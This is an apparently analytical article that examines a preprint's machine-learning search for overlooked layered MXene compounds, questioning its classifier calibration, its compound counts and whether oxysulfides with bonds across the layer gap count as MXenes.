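The same approach would be easy to apply to ml-MXenes. One forest would use only the symmetry information, and a second would use all the other descriptors. If the symmetry-only forest did nearly as well as the full one on difficult negatives such as CaAl2Si2, the other descriptors would add little. If the forest without symmetry did well, the distances and densities must contain real signs of the structure.

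Another possible check is to look at which descriptors the trees use most. scikit-learn scores each descriptor's importance by adding up how much splits on that descriptor lower the impurity, but according to its manual, this measure can be misleading when descriptors have many different values. A distance or density can take almost any value, whereas a structure's symmetry takes one of a limited number. The measure could therefore make symmetry look less important than it is.

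The forest could also use the source of the structures as a shortcut. If all the positives came from one research project and the negatives from another, it might separate them partly by small differences in how the two projects calculated distances. Those differences would no longer distinguish ml-MXenes from other crystals among the candidates, which came from the Materials Project and the OQMD.

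Even if the forest had learned little besides symmetry, it would have made a useful shortlist. Among compounds with the right ratio and elements, those with one of the three common symmetries are much more likely than the rest to contain M2XT2 sheets. But the list would have included any crystal with the right symmetry and the wrong spacing. Gadolinium oxysulfide, for example, has the symmetry P-3m1, so it might have scored highly whether or not it has a van der Waals gap.

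### What a score of 0.8 means

If a classifier is well calibrated, 80% of the structures it scores at 0.8 are ml-MXenes. Random forests are not always well calibrated, because averaging tends to pull their scores towards the middle; a score of 1 requires every tree to agree. A structure with a score of 0.8 may therefore have a more than 80% chance of being an ml-MXene. Grouping test structures by score and calculating the percentage of ml-MXenes in each group would show whether it does.

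Even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated on its training data, a score of 0.8 might not mean that a candidate has an 80% chance of being an ml-MXene. Half of the training structures were ml-MXenes, but the proportion among the 541 candidates could be quite different. In a balanced set, a score of 0.8 means that structures with such descriptors are four times as common among ml-MXenes as among other crystals. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are ml-MXenes, and that 4% of these score 0.8, compared with 1% of the other 900. Four ml-MXenes and nine other crystals would then have that score, so only 31% of the structures scoring 0.8 would be ml-MXenes.

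Bayes' rule gives the general result. If *s* is the score and *π* is the share of ml-MXenes among the candidates, the corrected probability is

P = sπ / [sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)]

The table shows this probability for two scores. The shares in the first column are illustrative.

| Share of ml-MXenes among candidates | Probability at a score of 0.8 | Probability at a score of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 68% |
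| 20% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 70% | 90% | 98% |

The true share is unknown. If all 50 compounds the team eventually listed are ml-MXenes, it is at least 50 out of 541, or 9%. It may be much higher, because many of the hypothetical compounds in the databases copy a known structure. If more than half the candidates have the right structure, a score of 0.8 understates the probability. The formula also assumes that the other crystals among the candidates resemble the negatives in the training set. If more of them look like MXenes, the probabilities in the table are too high.

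The forest kept 270 of the 541 candidates, or 49.9%. The error rates that Vahdat and colleagues found for their difficult negatives cannot apply here, because a classifier that wrongly accepted 51% of other crystals would have kept about 276 candidates even if none of the 541 were ml-MXenes. The Linköping forest, with its cut at 0.8, must have rejected a larger share of the crystals that were not ml-MXenes.

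That still leaves a wide range of possibilities. Suppose that the forest recognised 95% of the ml-MXenes among the candidates. Each of the following invented error rates would then lead to 270 hits:

| Share of other crystals wrongly accepted | ml-MXenes among the 541 | Correct hits among the 270 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 270 | 256 (95%) |
| 20% | 216 | 205 (76%) |
| 40% | 97 | 93 (34%) |

So almost all of the 270 entries could be correct, or two-thirds of them could be wrong. Someone could narrow this range by checking the atomic positions in the files of perhaps 50 randomly chosen hits and 50 randomly chosen rejects.

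The rejected candidates matter because the aim was to find forgotten compounds. Most classifiers of this kind use a cutoff of 0.5, and the team's stricter choice reduces false hits but loses some real ones. An ml-MXene with a score of 0.75 would be among the 271 candidates that went no further. Vahdat and colleagues instead accepted more false hits in order to miss as few real ones as possible, because later calculations could remove the mistakes. The Linköping team also had later checks, so it could probably have used a lower cutoff.

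In the 2022 work, the forest wrongly rejected 12 separable crystals, six of which contained halogens (the group that includes fluorine, chlorine and bromine) and three of which contained sulfur. Many of the compounds that the Linköping team was looking for contain these elements, so such losses might occur among them. But 12 cases are too few to show a particular weakness, since halogens and sulfur are common in layered crystals and the forest sorted other compounds of these elements correctly.

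### Known MXenes and the training data

The final list of 50 includes the 38 overlooked compounds and 12 that researchers had already recognised as MXenes. These 12 are good evidence that the classifier works only if they were not among the 525 positives. A forest with fully grown trees can classify most of its training examples almost perfectly, so finding one of them again would show little about how it performs on unfamiliar structures. The preprint's main text does not list the positives, so readers cannot tell from it which of the 12 were new to the forest.

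A random split between training and test data can put near-copies of a structure on both sides, which makes the measured accuracy too high. This is called leakage, and removing exact copies from the training set would not be enough to prevent it. For example, Ti2CCl2 has the same arrangement of atoms as Ti2CBr2 and Zr2CCl2, and differs from each only in one element and some distances. If those two were in the training set, Ti2CCl2 would hardly be a new structure for the test. Leakage also affects a random forest's built-in check, because a tree trained without one structure will probably have been trained on a close relative.

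Jablonka recommends making such tests harder by splitting the data by group or by date. For the ml-MXenes, a group split could train the forest without any lanthanide compounds and then test it on those alone. This would be especially relevant because all 11 of the new compounds that the team later made contain lanthanides. A date split could train the forest only on MXenes known before, say, 2020 and test whether it finds those reported later.

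Leakage would make the random forest's accuracy look better than it is, but it would not make any particular hit wrong. If the positive training examples included a calculated version of Gd2CCl2, the same structure in a database would have been easy to classify. The compound would still have that structure, which anyone can confirm from the atomic arrangement in its database file.

A researcher could have checked the 541 files by eye, or written a short program to look for planes of atoms in the order T, M, X, M, T. A fixed rule like this would have been easier to explain, but someone would have had to choose its limits. The gap between sheets is more than twice as wide in Ho2CBr2 as in Ho2CF2, so a rule that required a wide gap would miss the fluorine compounds. A classifier learns such limits from examples. It can also check far more files than a person can, which would matter more in a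 search with a looser filter.

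## From 270 machine hits to the compounds someone had made

The classifier's 270 hits were structures that looked like ml-MXenes, but probably no one had ever made most of them. To find those that chemists had made, Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues first checked the databases for experimental tags, which 33 of the hits had. They then searched the literature for hits that someone had made but that lacked a tag, and found 17 more. Chemists already knew 12 of these 50 compounds as MXenes, and the team calls the other 38 its "Treasure Chest".

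### How an entry gets its tag

In the Materials Project, the tag is a field named "theoretical", and the value "false" means someone has made the compound. A program sets the value by comparing each entry with the structures in the ICSD. One match with an experimental structure is enough to set it to "false", as a project member explained on the user forum in *How is the 'theoretical' tag determined?*. The program compares both the original structure and the relaxed one, in case the calculation has moved the atoms a long way.

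A missing experimental tag therefore means that the program found no match, which is weak evidence that nobody has made the compound. When the project member wrote, the program did not yet compare entries with ICSD structures that have partly filled positions, so a Y2Br2C1-x structure with some carbon atoms missing could not have led to a tag for the idealised Y2CBr2. The project was working on this gap and planned to add other collections, so the rules may be less strict today.

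An ICSD number does not guarantee a tag either, because the ICSD labels some of its structures as theoretical. In *Conflicts between theoretical tag and icsd_ids tag*, a user lists several entries in the March 2021 version of the Materials Project that had ICSD numbers but counted as theoretical. According to the reply, an entry stays theoretical if the ICSD labels every matching structure as theoretical.

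Some tags are wrong. Another forum thread, *Errors of determining if materials are experimentally observed*, concerns the zinc blende form of gallium nitride, a well-known semiconductor. Many articles describe this form, and it had several matching ICSD entries, but the Materials Project website showed it as not observed. A project member replied that it appeared to have the correct label, but the user looked again and found the error still there. A thorium compound from the 1960s could be mislabeled in the same way.

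The ICSD is also incomplete. Its publisher, FIZ Karlsruhe, notes that staff are still adding structures missing from earlier years, so a compound reported in the 1970s could gain a tag next year. The team's count of 33 tagged hits therefore reflects the database at the time of the search, and repeating it with the same classifier might give a different number.

### What the tags missed

The tags caught 33 of the 50 compounds (66%) but missed all eight that chemists first reported as MXenes, the ones on the list a specialist would be most likely to know.

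This may be partly because chemists usually make MXenes by etching, which often leaves gaps in the surface covering, and the program skipped crystals with partly filled positions. The sheets can also be stacked differently. *Semiconductive and Ferromagnetic Lanthanide MXenes Derived from Carbon Intercalated Two-dimensional Halides* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an erbium compound, Er2CCl2, that has the same sheets as a MXene made from a MAX phase but in a different stacking. A program that compares whole crystals would treat the two stackings as different structures, so a report of one would not produce a tag for the other. Recent articles may also not have been entered yet. It is unclear which reason applies to which of the eight.

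The tags caught 33 of the other 42 compounds, or 79%. Most of these came from traditional solid-state chemistry, in which researchers often grew a single crystal and published a full list of atom positions, the kind of result the ICSD was built for. Tags alone would have found most of the old compounds but none of the ones that chemists had made as MXenes.

Both percentages are probably too high, because they count only compounds that the team managed to find. Of the 237 hits without a tag, the literature search turned up reports for 17, or 7%. The other 220 may all be hypothetical, but some could be compounds that chemists described under an unexpected name or formula. (The number of different compounds among them may be smaller than 220, since one compound can have more than one entry.)

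Running the same literature search on the 33 tagged hits, while ignoring their tags, would give an estimate of how many compounds the search missed. If it found reports for 27 of them, its success rate would be 82%. At the same rate for untagged compounds, the nine that were not first reported as MXenes would imply a true total of about 11, with two still missing. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Here the estimate would probably be too low, because a compound that reached the ICSD is likely to be easier to find in the literature than one that did not.

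The preprint names only 16 of the 17 compounds that the literature search added. The total is still 50, but readers cannot check the unnamed compound.

### Eight, four and 38

The team sorted the 50 compounds by whether chemists had recognised them as MXenes, and when:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| First reported as MXenes, since 2011 | 8 |
| Made earlier and later recognised as MXenes | 4 |
| Made but never recognised as MXenes | 38 |
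| **Total** | **50** |

The group of four includes Zr2CCl2, from Corbett's 1986 article. Of the 38 in the last group, 36 date from before 2011. The other two appear to be hafnium compounds reported in 2013 and 2016.

"Never recognised" is too strong for at least six of the 38. One is Zr2CBr2. Wang and colleagues grew it the same way as Zr2CCl2, with bromide vapour instead of chloride, and called both compounds MXenes. The Linköping preprint cites their article and counts Zr2CCl2 as rediscovered, but leaves Zr2CBr2 in the Treasure Chest.

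The other five appear in the work of Fang and colleagues, a group based mainly in Ningbo, China. They heated metals with copper chloride or copper bromide to make layered halides such as ErCl, which have pairs of metal planes with nothing between them. They then reacted the halides with graphite, and carbon atoms moved into the empty positions. This produced Y2CCl2, Sc2CCl2, Gd2CCl2 and Lu2CCl2, which the group described as MXenes. The group's general formula also covers Gd2CBr2. The Linköping preprint cites this work too, yet all five are among its 38 compounds.

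The label is reasonable for Lu2CCl2 and Gd2CCl2 if it means that the old reports, rather than the compounds, remained unrecognised. Fang and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an attempt to make lanthanide MXenes, although other chemists had published the structure of Lu2CCl2 in 1987 and that of Gd2CCl2 in 1994. This defence does not work for Y2CCl2 and Sc2CCl2, because Fang and colleagues cite the 1986 article and mention both compounds as earlier examples of the structure.

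The preprint's treatment of Ta2CSe2 also counts against this defence. It classes the compound as rediscovered even though Loni and colleagues did not call it a MXene, so a compound that others have made and called a MXene should certainly count as rediscovered. Moving all six would change the groups to eight, ten and 32.

This correction shortens the list of forgotten compounds but hardly weakens the case for searching old records, because the Ningbo group worked on this kind of material and still overlooked earlier syntheses of some of its compounds. The preprint may have a similar problem, since the general formula of Fang and colleagues also covers Tb2CBr2 and Ho2CBr2, two of the 11 compounds the Linköping team presents as new.

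### Why the university counts 33

The preprint reports 38 overlooked compounds, while Linköping University announced "33 already existing MXenes" when *Science* published the article. The announcement does not list them or explain the number.

The university may have taken its figure from the 33 tagged hits, which include compounds that chemists already knew as MXenes and leave out overlooked compounds that the team found only by searching the literature. If so, it reported an intermediate step in the search as the final result.

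In its laboratory, the team remade five of the 38 compounds: Y2CCl2, Y2CBr2, Gd2CF2, Gd2CBr2 and Ho2CF2. Subtracting these also gives 33, the number of compounds the team identified but did not make. That would be a strange way to count "already existing" MXenes, however, because all five existed before the team remade them.

Removing the five compounds that Fang and colleagues had described also gives 33, and there is a plausible reason to remove them. Their work appeared in *Nature* on 22 July 2026, according to *新型二维材料镧系MXene首次合成* (Xia and Huang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the first lanthanide MXenes. The Linköping team posted its preprint the following month and cited only the earlier version of that work. A referee or a team member could have noticed the overlap before the *Science* article came out in October. But applying this rule strictly would also have removed Zr2CBr2,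 leaving 32.

None of these explanations has been directly confirmed. The team may have revised the list for some other reason, such as doubts about a particular structure or a different cutoff score. The *Science* article also lists two authors who are not on the preprint, Topias Jussila and Maarit Karppinen, though that may have nothing to do with the count.

The difference also changes how many members the work adds to the MXene family. The preprint reports 49, made up of 38 overlooked compounds and 11 new ones. With 33 overlooked compounds, the total would be 44. The larger number is easier to check because the preprint names the compounds and gives their scores.

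### A stricter cutoff

Based on the published scores, raising the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.9 would remove nine of the 38 compounds from the list.

If the scores are treated as probabilities, their average of about 0.85 would mean that one or two of the nine compounds are not ml-MXenes. This estimate is rough, but nine compounds are few enough for a person to check the atom positions in each file.

Two of the nine, Gd2CF2 and Ho2CF2, were among the five overlooked compounds that the team later remade. The team found that both had the expected layered structure. A stricter cutoff of 0.9 would have removed them from the list.

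Both contain fluorine, and the narrow gap between their sheets may explain their lower scores. If most of the positive training examples had wider gaps, many trees would have scored the fluorides lower. Two compounds are too few to establish this. Comparing the scores of fluorides, chlorides and bromides across all 270 hits would be a better test.

Since nine of the 38 scored between 0.8 and 0.9, there may well be others just below 0.8. Anyone could start looking for them by checking the 271 rejected candidates for experimental tags and opening the structure files of those that have one. This would take much less time than a literature search and would show whether the cutoff had excluded any forgotten MXenes.

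### What the model did and what people did

The classifier did only part of the work that the university attributes to AI. The evidence that someone had made a compound came from the tags and from published articles:

| Step | Done by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the 2:1:2 ratio and the allowed elements | Researchers | Search rules |
| Filtering the databases and merging the results | Program with fixed rules | 541 candidates |
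| Choosing the training examples | Researchers | 1,050 labelled structures |
| Scoring the candidates | Random forest | A score for each |
| Setting the cutoff at 0.8 | Researchers | 270 hits |
| Checking for experimental tags | Database lookup | 33 compounds |
| Searching the literature for missing tags | Researchers | 17 more compounds |
| Deciding which were already known as MXenes | Researchers | 12 known, 38 overlooked |

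The team could have checked the tags before using the classifier. It would have found the same 33 compounds, plus some tagged crystals of other kinds that a chemist could have sorted by looking at their structures. The classifier was more useful for the literature search, because looking up an untagged compound under all its possible names takes time. It left the team with 237 untagged candidates to consider instead of up to 508, but the team would have missed any forgotten MXene among the candidates the classifier rejected.

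## What the overlooked compounds are and whether they count as MXenes

Sixteen of the 38 overlooked compounds are oxysulfides, which combine a metal with oxygen and sulfur. Only 11 have the carbon or nitrogen core of an ordinary MXene, so the list would be shorter under a narrower definition of "MXene". More than half of the compounds probably have no weak gap where their sheets could separate.

### The list by family

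Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues give a date and a classifier score for each compound. The table uses the more common formula Gd2O2S instead of their Gd2SO2, and likewise puts nitrogen before sulfur, phosphorus or oxygen, as in U2N2S.

| Family | First report cited | Compounds and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Oxysulfides (16) | 1949 | Ce2O2S 0.988, La2O2S 0.948 |
| | 1958 | Pr2O2S 0.976, Nd2O2S 0.956, Sm2O2S 0.972, Eu2O2S 0.914, Gd2O2S 0.972, Tb2O2S 0.978, Dy2O2S 0.954, Ho2O2S 0.942, Er2O2S 0.968, Tm2O2S 0.962, Yb2O2S 0.916, Lu2O2S 0.960 |
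| | 1969 | Y2O2S 0.958 |
| | 1978 | Sc2O2S 0.888 |
| Carbide halides (9) | 1985 | Gd2CBr2 0.974 |
| | 1986 | Sc2CCl2 0.802, Y2CCl2 0.958, Zr2CBr2 0.976 |
| | 1987 | Lu2CCl2 0.952 |
| | 1991 | Gd2CF2 0.874 |
| | 1992 | Ho2CF2 0.848 |
| | 1994 | Gd2CCl2 0.966 |
| | 1995 | Y2CBr2 0.974 |
| Nitride halides (2) | 1986 | Sc2NCl2 0.984, Zr2NCl2 0.988 |
| Nitride oxide (1) | 1966 | Th2N2O 0.906 |
| Nitride sulfides (4) | 1969 | Th2N2S 0.956, U2N2S 0.960 |
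| | 2003 | Zr2N2S 0.912 |
| | 2013 | Hf2N2S 0.910 |
| Nitride phosphide (1) | 1969 | U2N2P 0.952 |
| Phosphide halides (3) | 2007 | La2PBr2 0.800, La2PI2 0.800, Y2PBr2 0.890 |
| Phosphide tellurides (2) | 2009 | Zr2PTe2 0.816 |
| | 2016 | Hf2PTe2 0.814 |

The 38 compounds come from fewer separate discoveries, since the team cites only 17 articles for them. H. A. Eick's 1958 article on rare-earth oxysulfides accounts for 12 of the compounds, and the 1986 article from Corbett's group accounts for five.

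Two of the citations look doubtful. The team dates Zr2N2S to 2003 but cites a 1969 article on light emission from yttrium oxysulfide, apparently by mistake. It also credits Zr2CBr2 to the 1986 article, whose title mentions only chlorides.

The preprint's claims about new chemistry depend a good deal on the oxysulfides. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues count 20 metals among the 38 compounds, including 16 metals that had not appeared in any MXene made before. Ten of those 16 are on the list only as oxysulfides. Without the oxysulfides, the list would shrink to 22 compounds and ten metals.

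The classifier gave the oxysulfides an average score of 0.953, compared with 0.925 for the carbide halides and 0.824 for the five phosphides that contain a halogen or tellurium. La2PBr2 and La2PI2 have scores of 0.800 although the team required more than 0.8, so their scores were presumably rounded down.

### What the early papers were about

The two oldest records, Ce2O2S and La2O2S, come from a series of papers on the 5f elements, the row of the periodic table that includes thorium, uranium and plutonium. The seventh paper covers both compounds and a plutonium one, Pu2O2S. In *Crystal chemical studies of the 5f-series of elements. X. Sulfides and oxysulfides*, Zachariasen (1949) later assigned more compounds of these elements and of cerium to known structure types. Lanthanum and cerium are not 5f elements, but they form similar compounds, which is probably why they appear beside plutonium.

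Pu2O2S is missing from the Linköping list, although it has the right ratio and all its elements are on the team's lists of elements. The two databases may have lacked the compound, the classifier may have scored it too low, or the team may have missed the evidence that someone had made it. That evidence is in the title of an article the team cites for two other compounds.

The atoms in Ce2O2S do occupy the same types of position as those in the MXene Tm2CF2. In AFLOW, an online library of crystal structure types, the sulfur in Ce2O2S is at the corner of the unit cell, and the cerium and oxygen atoms are at two heights above and below it. Carbon has the corner position in Tm2CF2, and thulium and fluorine have the other two types. According to AFLOW, later authors often name this structure type after CaAl2Si2, which has calcium between its layers where an ml-MXene has a gap.

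Eick's 1958 article covered the preparation, dimensions and chemical properties of the rare-earth oxysulfides. Eick called them "mono-thio oxides", a name that describes them as oxides in which one sulfur atom replaces one oxygen atom. Gd2O3, for example, becomes Gd2O2S.

Th2N2O, which scored 0.906, goes back to a 1966 article by R. Benz and Zachariasen. They mainly studied the thorium nitride Th3N4 and compared its crystal structure with that of Th2N2O, so someone may have described Th2N2O even earlier.

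In 1969, Benz and Zachariasen published the structures of a group of uranium and thorium compounds, three of which are on the Linköping list: U2N2P, U2N2S and Th2N2S. They wrote the uranium formula as U2N2X, where X was phosphorus, sulfur, arsenic or selenium. The Linköping filter accepted phosphorus and sulfur as core elements but not arsenic or selenium, so it excluded U2N2As and U2N2Se. The 1969 title gives the thorium formula with (N,O)2 in place of N2, which normally means that nitrogen and oxygen share the same positions. The real thorium compound may therefore have contained some oxygen, and the Th2N2S on the list may be an idealised version of it.

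The other record from 1969 is an article by H. Yamamoto, Y. Otomo and T. Kano on Y2O2S containing a little europium. They attributed faint extra lines in its spectrum to pairs of europium ions. Such an article would not normally be the first report of a compound, because researchers need a good sample before they can study its spectrum in this detail. Y2O2S was probably first synthesized before the date the preprint gives.

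None of these titles mentions sheets or layers. The researchers were classifying crystal structures, preparing new compounds or measuring light, and two-dimensional materials were not yet a field of research.

### Well known under other names

Specialists in other fields already knew some of the oxysulfides well, though MXene researchers had overlooked them. Gd2O2S is a scintillator, a material that gives off flashes of light when radiation strikes it. According to WebQC, a chemistry reference site, its ceramic form is used in radiation detectors, particularly in medical imaging equipment. The 1969 work on Y2O2S belongs to research on phosphors, a wider class of materials that absorb energy and release it as light.

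Chemists and physicists had also studied the carbide halides for their own reasons. The 1987 article on Lu2CCl2 described it as a lutetium chloride stabilised by carbon, much as Hwu had described the scandium compound. A 1991 German article presented Gd2CF2 as the first carbide fluoride of gadolinium. In 1992, J. K. Cockcroft and colleagues investigated the magnetism of Ho2CF2. The Linköping preprint cites their finding that it becomes antiferromagnetic below 3.7 kelvin, meaning that the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions.

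The newest compound on the list, Hf2PTe2, comes from a 2016 physics article on unusual electronic states in metals. MXenes had been known for five years by then, but MXene researchers could easily have missed the compound because the physicists were studying a different subject and wrote the formula as Hf2Te2P.

### Oxygen bonds on both sides of the gap

The more serious objection concerns structure. In a true ml-MXene, each termination bonds only to metal atoms in its own sheet. Gd2CCl2 fits this description. The Materials Project classes it as two-dimensional, with each chlorine atom bonded to three gadolinium atoms. It also classes Lu2CCl2 as two-dimensional, with three separate sheets in each unit cell. The database describes both structures as similar to a MAX phase.

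The Materials Project classes Gd2O2S as three-dimensional. Each oxygen atom bonds to four gadolinium atoms, three at a distance of 2.31 ångströms and one at 2.34. The crystal's symmetry makes the three bonds within a sheet equal, so the fourth, which is only about 1% longer, must run across the supposed gap to a gadolinium atom in the next sheet. The entries for samarium and neodymium oxysulfide show the same pattern.

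| Compound | Termination to metal in its own sheet (Å) | Termination to nearest metal across the gap (Å) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nd2O2S | 2.38 | 2.39 | 1.00 |
| Sm2O2S | 2.34 | 2.36 | 1.01 |
| Gd2O2S | 2.31 | 2.34 | 1.01 |
| Ho2CF2 | 2.38 | 2.62 | 1.10 |
| Ho2CBr2 | about 2.9 | about 5.2 | 1.8 |

The distances for Ho2CBr2 are estimated from the team's measurements, assuming that holmium and carbon are 2.50 ångströms apart, as in the Materials Project (2020) entry for Ho2CF2, and that the sheets stack in the same way. A bromine atom is then nearly twice as far from the metal across the gap as from the metal in its own sheet, much too far to form a bond.

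The width of the gap alone would not reveal the problem in Gd2O2S. Its unit cell is 3.852 ångströms wide, according to WebQC, so each oxygen atom lies 3.852/√3 = 2.224 ångströms to the side of its three nearest metal atoms. Its height above their plane follows from Pythagoras' theorem:

height = √(2.31² − 2.224²) ≈ 0.62 Å

The fourth gadolinium atom lies directly across the gap at 2.34 ångströms, and the oxygen atoms on that side are 0.62 ångströms nearer than their metal plane. The gap between the two planes of oxygen is therefore

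gap = 2.34 − 0.62 ≈ 1.7 Å

This is wider than the 1.44 ångströms the team measured in Ho2CF2, but the bonds across it are relatively shorter. A program that checked only the spacing between terminations could wrongly rank the oxysulfide as the better MXene.

In Gd2O2S, the metal planes are about 3.8 ångströms apart where sulfur lies between them, but only about 3.0 where oxygen does. In Ho2CF2, by contrast, the planes are closer across the carbon core, at about 2.7 ångströms, than across the gap between layers, at about 3.6. So the tightly bound layer in Gd2O2S consists of gadolinium and oxygen, and the sulfur that the preprint treats as the core lies between two such layers.

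The plutonium compound from the 1949 article supports this reading. An automatic analysis of the bonds in Pu2O2S, in the Crystallography Open Database's *Structure 2310990*, shows a flat network of plutonium and oxygen with the formula Pu2O2 and no sulfur. The analysis evidently counts only the shorter bonds, since plutonium must also bond to sulfur.

Some chemists have used these layers in reactions. *Revisiting the Crystal Structure of Layered Oxychalcogenides Ln2O2S2* (Mvélé, Sasaki and colleagues, 2023) discusses La2O2S2, a lanthanum compound with extra sulfur. Removing half of its sulfur produces a new, metastable form of La2O2S, and inserting copper produces La2O2Cu2S2. Both products closely resemble La2O2S2 in structure, as one would expect if the reactions changed the sulfur and left the lanthanum-oxygen layers largely intact.

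If someone did split an oxysulfide into sheets, it might therefore break at the sulfur, through the middle of what the preprint regards as a single MXene sheet. Even that would be difficult. The Materials Project assigns each Gd2O2 unit a charge of +2 and each sulfur ion a charge of −2, so the attraction between the layers and the sulfur is much stronger than van der Waals forces would be.

The same problem probably affects the nitride sulfides. The 2013 article that the team cites for Hf2N2S describes sulfur as "cross-linking" layers of hafnium and nitrogen. That would put the nitrogen inside the layers and the sulfur between them, whereas the preprint's scheme puts sulfur in the core and nitrogen on the surface. Benz and Zachariasen's formula U2N2X also groups the nitrogen with the metal, though a formula is much weaker evidence than bond lengths.

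Of the 38 compounds, 22 have oxygen or nitrogen in the termination position. The Materials Project's bond lengths show strong links across the gap in three of them, and most of the other oxysulfides probably have the same structure. The bond lengths in each file would need to be checked to tell whether Th2N2O, the nitride sulfides and U2N2P have these links too.

The classifier gave Gd2O2S a score of 0.972 and Gd2CCl2 a score of 0.966, although only Gd2CCl2 has separate sheets. The scores could be this close because the forest relied heavily on symmetry. Or, if the team labelled oxysulfides as ml-MXenes in the training data, the forest may have learned the team's own broad definition.

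### Fluorides and the width of the gap

Ho2CF2 is a borderline case. The Materials Project classes it as three-dimensional because each fluorine atom bonds to three nearby holmium atoms and to a fourth, 10% farther away, across the gap between layers. But the Linköping team describes the 1.44-ångström space between its fluorine planes as a van der Waals gap.

The usual sizes of atoms suggest that this description is generous. Fluorine atoms on opposite sides of the gap are about 2.5 ångströms apart, after allowing for the sideways shift between the two planes. Fluorine atoms that touch without bonding are normally about 2.9 ångströms apart, so the sheets of the fluoride are unusually close together. In Ho2CBr2, facing bromine atoms are about 3.9 ångströms apart, slightly more than the 3.7 expected for bromine atoms that touch without bonding, and chemists would ordinarily call this a van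 der Waals gap.

Other researchers had already been cautious about calling such fluorides MXenes. For Y2CF2, which the preprint includes among the compounds first reported as MXenes, it cites a 2019 article by Daniel Druffel and colleagues whose title describes the material as a "3D crystalline stack of MXene-like sheets".

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues argue that the wider spacing in the bromides means weaker coupling between sheets, which should let other atoms or molecules enter and make the sheets easier to separate. They also point to earlier work in which chemists replaced fluorine terminations with bromine, widening the gap and improving separation. The same treatment might work on Ho2CF2, but it would produce sheets of a different compound.

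The preprint's main text reports no attempt to separate the sheets of any of these compounds. Ti2CCl2 has been separated, which is encouraging for the chlorides and bromides. The five phosphides with bromine, iodine or tellurium on their surfaces may also be good candidates, because large terminations tend to go with wide gaps between sheets. These phosphides have some of the lowest scores on the list, so score would be a poor way to choose which compounds to try first.

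The narrow gap also occurs among the new compounds. Five of the 11 are fluorides, including Tm2CF2, whose gap of about 1.43 ångströms is almost the same as that of Ho2CF2.

### Competing definitions

The argument for including all 38 compounds depends on the preprint's definition. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues define an ml-MXene by its structural motif and allow "related light elements" in the core as well as carbon and nitrogen. They acknowledge that the list goes beyond the carbides and nitrides that MXene researchers usually study.

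The oxysulfides qualify as MXenes if the only test is the position of the core atom. In the Materials Project's structure for Gd2O2S, each sulfur atom has six gadolinium neighbours at the corners of a distorted octahedron, three above and three below, the same arrangement as around carbon in Gd2CCl2. But the strongest objection to the list comes from the second part of the preprint's own definition, which says that separating the solid "would yield two-dimensional M2XT2 sheets". An oxysulfide with strong bonds across its gap would not meet this condition unless someone found a way to break those bonds and leave the sheets whole.

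The authors present the 38 compounds as "experimentally grounded starting points" for exploring new chemistry. They call them "candidates" in the abstract and "MXene-like" elsewhere. These are reasonable terms for compounds that still need testing, but in the closing discussion the authors add all 38 to the MXene family without qualification.

The team is interested in sulfur and phosphorus because earlier attempts to put these elements into MXenes, mostly ones containing titanium, usually left them on the surface rather than in the core. The team suggests that rare-earth metals could stabilise a core of sulfur or phosphorus. La2PBr2 and Y2PBr2 are promising examples. The oxysulfides are weaker examples because their sulfur may be better understood as lying between layers.

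The older definition is much narrower. VahidMohammadi and colleagues, including Rosén, restricted M to early transition metals and X to carbon, nitrogen or both. They noted that oxygen can replace some of the carbon or nitrogen in ordinary carbides and nitrides, and said researchers should investigate whether this also happens in MXenes. Replacing a few core atoms with oxygen would still be a much smaller change than in Th2N2O, where the preprint assigns the whole core to oxygen.

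The same review contains an argument for being less strict about the gap. MXenes can be made from MAX phases, whose layers are strongly bonded, so two-dimensional sheets do not have to come from a solid with van der Waals gaps. It also describes MXenes whose sheets collapse together and interact strongly after chemists remove the bromine from their surfaces. A solid can therefore have strong links between its layers and still be closely related to a MXene.

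But chemists do not call a MAX phase a MXene until they have removed the A element. By the same reasoning, an oxysulfide might at best be a starting material for sheets. If the sulfur were removed, the remaining sheets would contain only metal and oxygen, so they would not be M2XT2 sheets.

Extending the name to lanthanides is less controversial. Xia and Huang report that the Ningbo group also calls its lanthanide carbide halides MXenes. Changing the metal does not alter the carbide core or the halogen surfaces.

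Linköping University also puts structure ahead of composition. It says the most important thing about MXenes is that they consist of only a few atomic layers, which gives them a very large surface area for their weight. That advantage depends on being able to separate the sheets, or at least get other substances between them, so it is a poor argument for including crystals whose sheets are strongly bonded to each other.

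The number of compounds that count as MXenes changes greatly with the requirements:

| Requirement | Compounds out of 38 |
|---|---|
| The preprint's list of metals, core elements and terminations | 38 |
| Chlorine, bromine, iodine or tellurium on the surface, so probably a weak gap | 14 |
| A core of carbon or nitrogen | 11 |
| A carbon or nitrogen core and probably a weak gap | 9 |
| A carbon or nitrogen core and an early transition metal | 6 |

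Other groups had already described six of the nine compounds in the fourth row as MXenes or covered them with a general formula. The other three are Y2CBr2, Sc2NCl2 and Zr2NCl2. Counting the two fluorides as well would raise the number from three to five.

Most of this dispute does not apply to the 17 compounds that the team prepared in the laboratory. None were oxysulfides, and all were carbides with fluorine, chlorine or bromine on their surfaces.

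## Testing the list in the laboratory

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues made 17 compounds. Other chemists had already made six of them, and the team reports the other 11 as new. The products have the layered structure of an ml-MXene, but making them was a weak test of the classifier. The team's count of seven metals new to the MXene family is too high, because a group in Ningbo had already made MXenes from three of them.

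### Choosing what to make

To pick its targets, the team grouped the classifier's results by metal, core element and termination, then looked for the combinations that scored most consistently as ml-MXenes. Rare-earth carbides with halogen terminations came out best. (The rare earths are scandium, yttrium and the lanthanides.)

A chemist could have chosen the same group without a classifier. Eight of the nine carbide halides among the 38 overlooked compounds contain a rare earth. The lanthanides resemble one another chemically, so replacing gadolinium with its neighbour terbium is an obvious next experiment. Stability calculations had also supported this choice. According to *Pivotal Role of Surface Terminations in MXene Thermodynamic Stability*, the lanthanide MXenes most likely to be stable mostly have halogens on their surfaces.

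The scores of the 38 compounds alone do not explain the choice, since the oxysulfides score higher on average than the carbide halides. The team must have relied on the wider set of candidates, chemical judgement, or both.

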